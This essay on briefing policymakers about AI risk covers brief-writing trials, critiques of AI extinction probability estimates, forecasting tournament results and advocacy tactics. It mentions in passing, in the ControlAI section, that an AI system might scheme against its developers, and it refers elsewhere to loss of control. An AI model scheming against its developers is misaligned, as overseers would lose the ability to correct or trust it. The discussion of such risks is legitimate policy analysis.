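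Greenway wanted officials to use other tools as well. One was the energy department's 2050 Calculator, which let ministers choose from more than 20,000 versions of Britain's future energy system. Digital teams had also shown ministers working prototypes of new services to let them see how real people would cope with a policy. He also praised officials who admitted that they were making a best guess, published their assumptions and asked outsiders to improve them. Most forum writers do something similar when they publish a long post and ask for criticism.

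Some of this criticism is hard to answer. The DWP template had no place for assumptions, and a drafter could follow it exactly without admitting any doubt. But a short brief can include both. Jary and Bryant-Smith tell officials to separate fact from opinion and to give the weaknesses of their own recommendation. An official can state an assumption in one line, such as "we have assumed that no major company would leave Britain".

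The alternatives have limits too. A minister who has explored 20,000 energy systems still has to announce one policy, and someone has to write down what it is and why the minister chose it. A calculator also contains assumptions, which a minister may find harder to spot in a formula than in a sentence. Calculators work best where people have decent figures for the parts, such as how much electricity a wind farm produces. Nobody has figures of that quality for the steps in an AI catastrophe, so an AI risk calculator would mostly turn the user's guesses into a result that looks like a measurement.

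Most of the delays Greenway describes come from clearance. A longer paper would give the teams clearing it more to argue about. Early conversations with the minister would help more, and DWP already told officials to speak to the minister's private secretary before sending anything.

One proposed reform would deal with hidden assumptions directly. GCcollab's *Advice to ministers*, an undated prototype for a pilot in the British civil service, sets out a submission as a wiki page with links to earlier advice and a table with columns for pros, cons and unknowns. The "unknowns" column is a small change, but it would oblige officials to state what they don't know or leave a visible blank. The prototype contains only placeholder text, so it doesn't show whether ministers would like the format. New Zealand has chosen more checking, and requires its agencies to assess the quality of their policy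 advice every year and put the results in their annual reports. The two-page briefing was still standard there eight years after Greenway's article.

### A trial of policy briefs

Civil servants can explain why they want short papers, but their reasons don't show that short papers change anyone's mind. Two experiments have tested how people who work in or near government respond to research summaries. They show what a summary can achieve, but neither compared a short version with a long one, so they can't settle whether the forum post or the brief works better.

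In *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) emailed more than 75,000 people, mostly subscribers to newsletters about international development. The 807 who completed the opening survey were highly educated, and most worked for aid organisations, charities or governments. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 200. The first group got a brief about whether farming projects improve children's nutrition. The second got the same brief with an opinion piece by the economist Lawrence Haddad, and the third got both pieces, but with the opinion piece credited to an unnamed researcher. The fourth got a placebo, a brief on another development topic.

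The nutrition brief summarised a review that found little or no effect on children's nutrition, possibly because the studies were too small to detect one. It therefore advised caution, especially about biofortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients).

The brief worked best on people who had no opinion beforehand. Compared with the placebo, it raised the share of readers with an opinion on how strong the evidence was by 27 percentage points for biofortification and 17 for home gardens. People who formed an opinion during the study also gave ratings closer to the review's than those who already had one. The ratings below run from 1 (weak evidence) to 4 (very strong).

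| | Biofortification | Home gardens |
|---|---|---|
| Average among people who already had a view | 2.7, then 2.4 | 2.9, then 2.6 |
| Average among people who formed one during the study | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Rating that fits the review | 1 | 2 |

Beynon and colleagues concluded that the brief had little effect on existing beliefs, and *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), a journal article on the same trial, reported no evidence that it changed them. The original tables leave some room for doubt. The combined results for the three versions of the brief list the same changes for biofortification ratings as for a different question, which looks like a copying error. In the separate results for each version, the ratings fell by 0.44 to 0.67 points compared with the placebo. But people who had just formed a view gave low ratings, which pulled the average down,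 so this fall doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

The people who believed most strongly in the projects rated the brief as more convincing than other readers did, but mostly kept their views. An official who compliments an advocate's paper in a meeting may likewise not have changed their mind.

Adding an opinion piece made no clear difference to readers' beliefs, but those who saw Haddad's name were more likely to say they would send the brief to someone else. One week later, 84 of the 141 people who had planned to tell someone about a brief said they had done so. Only 26 had planned to change a policy or practice, and nine of them said they had done so.

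All of this is self-reported. To see how many people would exaggerate, the researchers had asked at the start about an expert who didn't exist, and about one person in 20 claimed to know him. A bigger problem is that only 412 people answered the survey straight after reading, and 233 were left after three months. The people who volunteered and stayed were probably keener on research than the average official.

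The trial is also a hard test of the short brief. Readers were emailed about a subject they might not have been working on, and the brief described the evidence as inconclusive and named no decision for them to make. A submission goes to a minister who has to make a decision by a deadline, so its effect might be much larger.

### Brazilian mayors and reminder letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, run in partnership with a national association that the mayors already trusted. Brazilian voters elect mayors directly, and mayors have considerable power over local policy, so the experiments involved people who could make decisions.

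The first experiment tested whether officials want research. The 764 participants, most of them mayors, received tickets for a lottery for a trip to the United States. They could give up some tickets to learn what a study had found about a programme for young children, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. About three quarters changed their estimates after seeing the result, and Hjort and colleagues found no sign that participants dismissed results they disliked.

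The mayors also gave more weight to larger studies, but the increase was much smaller than Bayes' rule calls for. One American study had about 38 times as many participants as another. By the researchers' rough calculation, a perfect Bayesian would have given it 38 times as much weight relative to their earlier belief, but the officials gave it about five times as much. An official who reads that a result comes from "a large study" may miss how much better it is than a small one, so a brief has to spell out the difference.

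The second experiment, held at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016, measured what mayors did. The researchers chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. A local instructor explained that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes, described the supporting studies and took questions. Of those invited, 37.9% attended, and they left with a printed brief.

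Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Of the municipalities whose mayors hadn't been invited, 31.7% sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

Mayors who chose to attend may have cared more about taxes in the first place, so the researchers didn't simply compare them with everyone else. They compared all the invited mayors with all the others, and worked out how large the effect on those who attended must have been to produce the difference. The figures imply roughly four extra municipalities for every 100 invitations:

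0.379 × 10.3 = 3.9 percentage points

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21 points. The session probably worked, but its true effect could be much smaller than 10 points or twice as large. Mayors' and tax officials' answers gave similar estimates, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

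It is also hard to say how much the printed brief contributed, because everyone who received it in the room had just heard a half-hour talk and had the chance to ask questions. The researchers later emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who hadn't come, and few clicked on it. That fits the advice in British departments to speak to the minister's office before sending the paper. Tax officials in the municipalities whose mayors had attended also ended up with more accurate beliefs about the letters, perhaps because the mayors had something short to pass on.

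Hjort and colleagues admit that a plain recommendation to send reminder letters, with no research behind it, might have worked just as well. They had also picked an easy policy, since the letters are cheap and not politically sensitive, and several randomised trials had shown that they work. A law requiring AI companies to get a licence would cost far more and have powerful opponents, and no trials have shown that such a law prevents catastrophes.

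## The case against using AI risk probabilities in policy

Advocates of laws restricting AI have no trials to cite, so they usually point to how likely they think a catastrophe is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on those estimates. They object to a state using them to justify costly restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and change, but they don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts.

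### Three ways to defend a probability

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers. The past cases used for an estimate are called the reference class, and choosing them always takes some judgement. For car insurance, the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could have counted failed negotiations, countries that left international agreements, or forced changes of currency.

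Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even a lot of relevant data may not make a risk estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a statistical pattern, and extended the pattern to estimate the probability of an attack that kills everyone. The result was 3 in a billion over 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The pattern holds over about a thousandfold increase in death tolls, but the calculation extends it by another factor of ten million.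 If the trend line bent down very slightly, the estimate could be 1,000 times lower.

A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Data from nuclear tests and some physics show how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments develop. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control the result.

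Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of that idea in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. They object that nobody has good enough evidence for AI risk probabilities.

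### Why a government has to give reasons

A poor guess might still be the best one available, so Narayanan and Kapoor need another reason why a government shouldn't act on it. They say that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans open AI models, the companies and researchers who lose out are entitled to an explanation, and a 3% risk estimate isn't enough unless the forecasters can explain how they reached it.

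This puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because advocates are using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom.

The exact figure matters a great deal when an official uses it in a cost-benefit calculation. With about 8 billion people in the world, a 1% chance that everyone dies counts as 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance as 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a government could stop AI development because someone's hunch was 1% rather than 0.01%. Officials may also interpret a number differently than forecasters do. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

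The legitimacy argument is strongest against a probability given without reasons. A step-by-step argument like Carlsmith's gives reasons that a minister could repeat in Parliament, but many reasonable people reject some of its steps, so it might fail the legitimacy test too. If it does, the test may be too strict. If most national security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack next year at 5%, no minister would ignore them just because they lacked a reference class. But those experts could probably point to troop movements or intercepted orders, and the minister would rely on that evidence much more than on the 5%.

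### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor use the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind, to show how widely the guesses vary. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and released the results with *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds.

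The institute could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so it paid for persuasive arguments, accurate short-term forecasts and good guesses about what other participants would forecast. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, should work if careful people expect other careful people to get close to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works where there is little evidence, and they suspect that participants in future tournaments will start from the medians published after this one.

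"Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. These were the forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.25% | Close to 0 |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| 75th percentile | 12% | 1% |

The experts' median in the tournament was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a 75th percentile 48 times the 25th. An official who quotes only the experts' 3% leaves out both disagreements.

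After months of argument, neither side had materially moved the other, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them had kept their views, according to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*. It also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a further study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

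Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people mostly kept the beliefs they brought to the tournament, because they had so little evidence to learn from. The climate results fit that explanation. Both groups had decades of data on global warming, and their forecasts were much the same.

The tournament's design may also be part of the cause. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and he didn't notice anyone with much expertise in machine learning. He would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would pass human abilities.

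The estimates also depend on which experts took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend months discussing it. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about AI researchers and forecasters in general, and they think a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment among safety advocates. Averaging these people's answers can't remove a bias they share.

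The wording of the question can make a bigger difference than any of this. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, quoted by titotal, it gave examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before asking people to complete "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Since the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, we can't tell which mattered more. One of its employees guessed that the effect would be weaker on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities.

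### Could a track record show whom to believe?

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an official can't use their track records to decide whom to trust, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overestimates every event rarer than that. F is clearly better, but they calculate that a 95% chance of F getting the better score would require on the order of a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or 100 million with the logarithmic score, a common alternative. They conclude that nobody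 could detect G's overestimation from real forecasts.

The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so either could score better by getting more predictable questions. If they answer the same questions, this luck cancels out, and their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Call G's minimum e, which is 0.01 here, and the true probability p. When p is below e, F gains about e − p on G if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(e/p) if it does. Averaged over all questions, F's lead is about e²/4 per question. The variance of that lead, which measures how much luck moves it around, is also about e²/4. For 95% confidence, the average lead has to be 1.645 times its standard error:

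number of questions = 1.645² × (e²/4) ÷ (e²/4)² = 10.8 ÷ e² ≈ 108,000

The number falls from about 100 million to about 110,000. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score, compared with Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a trillion.

The figure of 110,000 is too low because the formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve. Only about 1,100 of the events have a true probability below 1%, and only five or six of those will happen, so a couple more or fewer can change who wins. Allowing for this raises the figure to about 140,000.

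That is still far more than anyone could use in practice. The whole tournament had 172 questions. But a tester who suspects G of this habit could skip the ordinary questions and ask only about very rare events. If G gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, G has probably been overestimating, because there was only about a 5% chance of that result if 1% was right:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

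Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about ordinary track records but wrong to say this kind of error can't be detected. Their reference-class objection is harder to answer, because a forecaster who predicts rare floods and bank failures well may have no special skill with AI.

They also argue that scoring forecasters pushes their estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster with only a rough range will lean towards the top of it. More precisely, they explain in a footnote, the score rewards people for reporting the average of their range, which a few high possibilities can pull well above the middle. That shouldn't matter much to a government, which has to budget for the average risk anyway.

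### Replies to the essay

Critics answer that officials who stop using numbers will still have to describe the risk, and that a word like "negligible" hides the same guess. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast something that has never happened when they say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. They also say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. Readers can dispute that limit only because Narayanan and Kapoor gave a figure.

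Uncertainty also means that nobody knows the risk is low, as a reader commented under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. A rule requiring companies to report serious AI accidents would probably do some good even if the risk is negligible, but it would be nowhere near enough if the true risk were 20%.

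*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* goes further, arguing that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this 1% is the kind of number they distrust. The argument still makes a good case for research, which costs little and restricts nobody, but a weaker one for a ban.

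Doing nothing can also depend on a probability that nobody has stated. Imagine a safety rule that costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of an AI disaster costing $10 trillion. It is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%:

$10 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.002

A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 0.2%. This framing makes the minister's task easier, because officials only have to argue about whether the chance is above or below that figure. They would still have to guess whether the rule halves the risk. A minister who thinks the state has no right to impose the rule on such thin evidence can reject it without implying any probability, so this reply doesn't defeat the argument about legitimacy.

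Another comment under the essay raises a problem for both sides. A policy adviser needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, and p(doom) doesn't measure that. For asteroids, we can estimate the danger if nobody tries to deflect them, and then how much deflection would reduce it. For AI there is no obvious equivalent of doing nothing, because companies already try to make their systems do what users want. Someone with a low p(doom) might think AI is harmless, or might expect governments to act in time. In the second case, an official who cites the estimate as a reason not to act has misunderstood it.

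### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what occurred.

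| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here. Each result was two to four times as likely under their forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios using Bayes' rule, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four probably reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

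Across all 38 questions in the tournament, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's side arguments, that anyone who insists on using the extinction figures should prefer the superforecasters' because trained forecasters usually beat experts.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would take out of the air, the experts by more. Experts may expect faster progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

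Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. These results matter for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects instead of extinction forecasts. People can at least check milestone forecasts, but a department that planned around the superforecasters' view of AI in 2022 would have been unprepared by 2025.

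Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't show who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how dangerous they thought AI was. There is also little evidence that short-range forecasting skill carries over to distant events, as *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* points out, citing a literature review by Muehlhauser.

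AI has improved faster than the superforecasters expected, but that doesn't necessarily mean they should raise their extinction estimate a lot. After the tournament, the institute tested a similar case by asking them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, exists by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still only a third of the experts' original 3%. Most of them apparently thought that humanity would survive even if AGI arrived, and AI's scores on mathematics tests can't show whether they were right.

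The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he says yes, the superforecasters will have been wrong again about the speed of AI, but the dispute over extinction could continue. Scott Alexander noted that even survival until 2100 would hardly settle it. The median expert gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction by AI, and the median superforecaster gave it 99.62%. Someone who initially trusted both figures equally would be only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters after seeing humanity survive.

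## Softening the message or stating it plainly

An advocate who gets half an hour with an official has to decide whether to bring up extinction, even though forecasters haven't settled how likely it is. Some advocates try to keep officials listening by starting with familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks or job losses, and asking for something modest. Others think this misleads officials about why the advocate came and wastes the meeting.

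People in this dispute mix up two decisions: how frankly to describe the danger and how much to ask for. One advocate can tell a minister that AI might kill everyone and ask only for a rule requiring companies to report accidents, while another can mention only cyberattacks and ask for a licensing system.

### The case for starting with familiar risks

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that people who go into AI policy because they fear the end of the world often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound". Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, imagines a senior policymaker who has already dealt that morning with a land war in Europe, the threat of rising prices, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD explains that something like a god will arrive in two years and everyone will die unless the policymaker deals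 with it now.

Suppose the policymaker wants to help. Their staff have to take on another subject, and the experts they consult contradict each other. Export controls anger a very large industry, a new institute takes money and people from something else, and a new law uses up political favours. The policymaker may end up preventing a disaster most people had never heard of, only for the advocate to come back and say that this was the bare minimum. Clark's story helps explain why a policymaker might prefer a visitor with a smaller request, though he doesn't tell advocates to hide their fears.

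Clark has argued for smaller requests elsewhere. *GPT2 five years on*, a forum post, quotes his 2024 look back at an early OpenAI language model, in which he says that in policy "a little goes a long way". He would rather push a couple of ideas that look good in every future than bet on one confident theory of what will go wrong. He also warns that proposals built around a risk tend to give a regulator a lot of power, which governments rarely give back. Such a regulator would oversee companies including his own, Anthropic, so he has an interest in how much power it gets. An advocate could keep requests small, as he advises, and still be blunt about the danger.

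In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against talking about extinction, though they take the risk seriously and want laws to reduce it. They argue that politicians respond to what voters care about, and that voters rank AI well below problems like war and unemployment. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, the ones about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

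Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the well-known open letters and the first international AI safety summit, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

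A larger trial also suggests that talk of extinction may do little to make people act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The post also reports experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

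The polling is less clear than the experiments. The forum post, citing the Seismic Foundation, reports that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach, who works at the foundation, and his colleagues also cite it but describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions, but an advocate should check either one before putting it in a brief.

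The post's best example is British child safety law. After a girl called Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful material Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act eventually followed, and it covered far more than her case. The hope is that a fight over chatbots and children could grow in the same way. It might, but the Online Safety Act still deals with what people see online. A government could pass a strict law on chatbots for children without doing anything about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

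All of this is about the public, and a lawmaker who spends 45 minutes with a specialist is in a different position from someone answering a survey. The forum post acknowledges that warnings of extinction have won over parliamentarians. Voters still matter, because lawmakers have to choose between many causes. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), points out that people tell pollsters they support safety rules but barely mention AI safety when asked what matters most to them. A politician may therefore agree with an entire briefing and still not act on it.

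Leicht doesn't want advocates to solve this with a mass movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that the right policies change too quickly. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be demanding something nobody could carry out. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his fear that such a movement would "muddy the policy conversation".

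### Soares's case for courage

Few of these writers say outright that advocates should play down the risk of extinction in private meetings with officials. People mostly seem to give that advice in conversation, and public accounts of it tend to come from those who rejected it. One of them, Nate Soares, uses *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) to urge everyone who worries about AI, especially people in policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often".

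Soares thinks that if an advocate sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, the official will treat it as a shameful belief. He describes a dinner where he had encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares can't share all the details of such dinners, so nobody else can check how typical the official was.

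By courage he means the content of what people say. He accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature weakened and passed before the governor vetoed it. He had told friends who were drafting it to say much more clearly that AI could cause extinction, and to give the rules some force. One of them thought the veto proved him wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought it supported his advice. He noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a gift to China or to the biggest companies, as if AI were an ordinary new industry. By his account, the bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, which looks odd if its supporters think everyone may die, and he writes that "people can often tell when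 you're being fishy."

He admits that each of them read the veto as support for what they already thought. If the veto was about as likely under either theory, neither of them should have become more confident.

Soares therefore relies more on the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, which he says is blunt. Before publication, they approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people they reached through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, also reacted well.

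But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had agreed to endorse it in public. A cautious advocate would have predicted roughly this, because a member of Congress has to explain an endorsement to voters, while Bernanke risks little by giving one. Soares was also asking his readers to pre-order the book, so he had a reason to present its reception favorably. His friend from SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising, but added that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

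The point about fishiness is a stronger argument than the endorsements. An official who later learns that an advocate's real fear was extinction may wonder what else the advocate left out. Advocates can avoid this problem by stating their reasons, even when their requests are modest. The drafters could have said that they thought AI might kill everyone and that safety reports were the most they expected the legislature to accept that year.

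### Wasil's meetings with congressional staff

Akash Wasil took a softer line in Washington and later had doubts about it. In 2023 he was working at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, on its response to a government agency's request for comments on holding AI companies accountable. He wanted to know how people in Congress would react to ideas such as licences for the most advanced AI. He asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never talked to congressional staff, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

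He went anyway, and had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June, he says in a dialogue on LessWrong (Akash and hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*). He got most of them by sending a short email to staff who worked on technology policy.

Wasil had expected more officials to laugh at the idea of extinction from AI. Many said they could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and some were already worried about it. They were very busy, and grateful for an explanation of what a large language model is. Most were glad that somebody else was thinking about the problem but had no plans to do anything themselves. Only about one office in ten was considering a serious role in legislation.

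The staff kept asking for a short draft bill, which he hadn't brought. His group's response to the agency was more than 20 pages long, and he later wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through the trip he made a one-page handout about his organisation and its proposals, which he should have had from the start. He could have learned most of this before he left from an official template for a brief.

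He had also played down loss of control over AI, a danger that worried him a great deal. He openly listed it among the risks but rarely made it his main point. He said he would probably emphasise it more if he were starting again. He was surprised by how much the AI safety circle in Washington discouraged directness, though he thought some of its members really would lose influence if they were completely frank.

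By the end of the trip, Wasil knew about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. He thought finding them was probably most of what he achieved. One reader objected that he had said nothing about congressional committees, whose chairs largely decide which bills move, and that the least powerful offices are the easiest to meet. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important.

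His account is good evidence about what staff wanted from him in writing, since many of them asked for the same thing. It is much weaker evidence about softening the message, because he gave nearly everyone a similar pitch and we can't tell how many allies a blunter one would have won him. He also warned that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never tell him he had wasted their time.

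### How ControlAI briefs lawmakers

While Wasil was in Washington, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement he had helped draft. According to the statement, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability of extinction, doesn't explain how it would happen and proposes no policy, which probably made it easier for people who disagree about all three to sign. Wasil had expected little from it, but he later thought his small part in it had mattered more than a hundred times as much as many other things he did.

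ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, opens its briefings with this statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser García Martínez (2025) describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Most knew AI mainly from using chatbots for small tasks, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

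García Martínez found that if she began with "AI poses an extinction risk", people naturally asked "How so?", and she then had to prove it as a campaigner nobody had heard of. So she reads out the statement and hands over the list of names. Some parliamentarians notice Bill Gates's name. She tells them she too was surprised to see the people building the technology on the list, and wondered what was worrying them. She explains how AI works only after this, when they want to know.

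This reverses the order of a report like Carlsmith's, where the reader has to judge each step before accepting that there is a danger. Lawmakers rely on experts for most subjects, so this order suits them. But a list of worried experts can't show how likely the danger is, and it leaves out the experts who wouldn't sign, whom Clark's imaginary policymaker also hears from.

Some parliamentarians suspect that the chief executives are exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This answers the doubt about motives well, but sincere people can still be wrong. Briefers should also be careful with dates. García Martínez counts Nobel Prize winners among the 2023 signatories, but Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind won their prizes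 in 2024.

For the explanation itself she borrows the idea of inferential distance, and quotes Yudkowsky's advice to start further back than seems necessary. In practice this means:

- She replaces terms like "AGI" and "frontier systems" with plain descriptions.
- Before she says that an AI system might scheme against its developers, she explains that "AI is grown, not built". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a neural network learns from data, and its developers understand little of what goes on inside it.
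- She compares AI to bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies must show to be safe before people use them.
- When someone dismisses the risk, she looks for the belief behind it. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, so she suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly.

Another reason she keeps the pitch simple is that lawmakers who support a campaign have to defend it to colleagues and constituents in their own words. A clever argument is useless to them if they can't remember it. Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities, for example, would be hard to repeat at a public meeting.

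One in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to back ControlAI's campaign in public, acknowledging the concern that AI could cause extinction and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the start that lawmakers would never sign anything so strongly worded.

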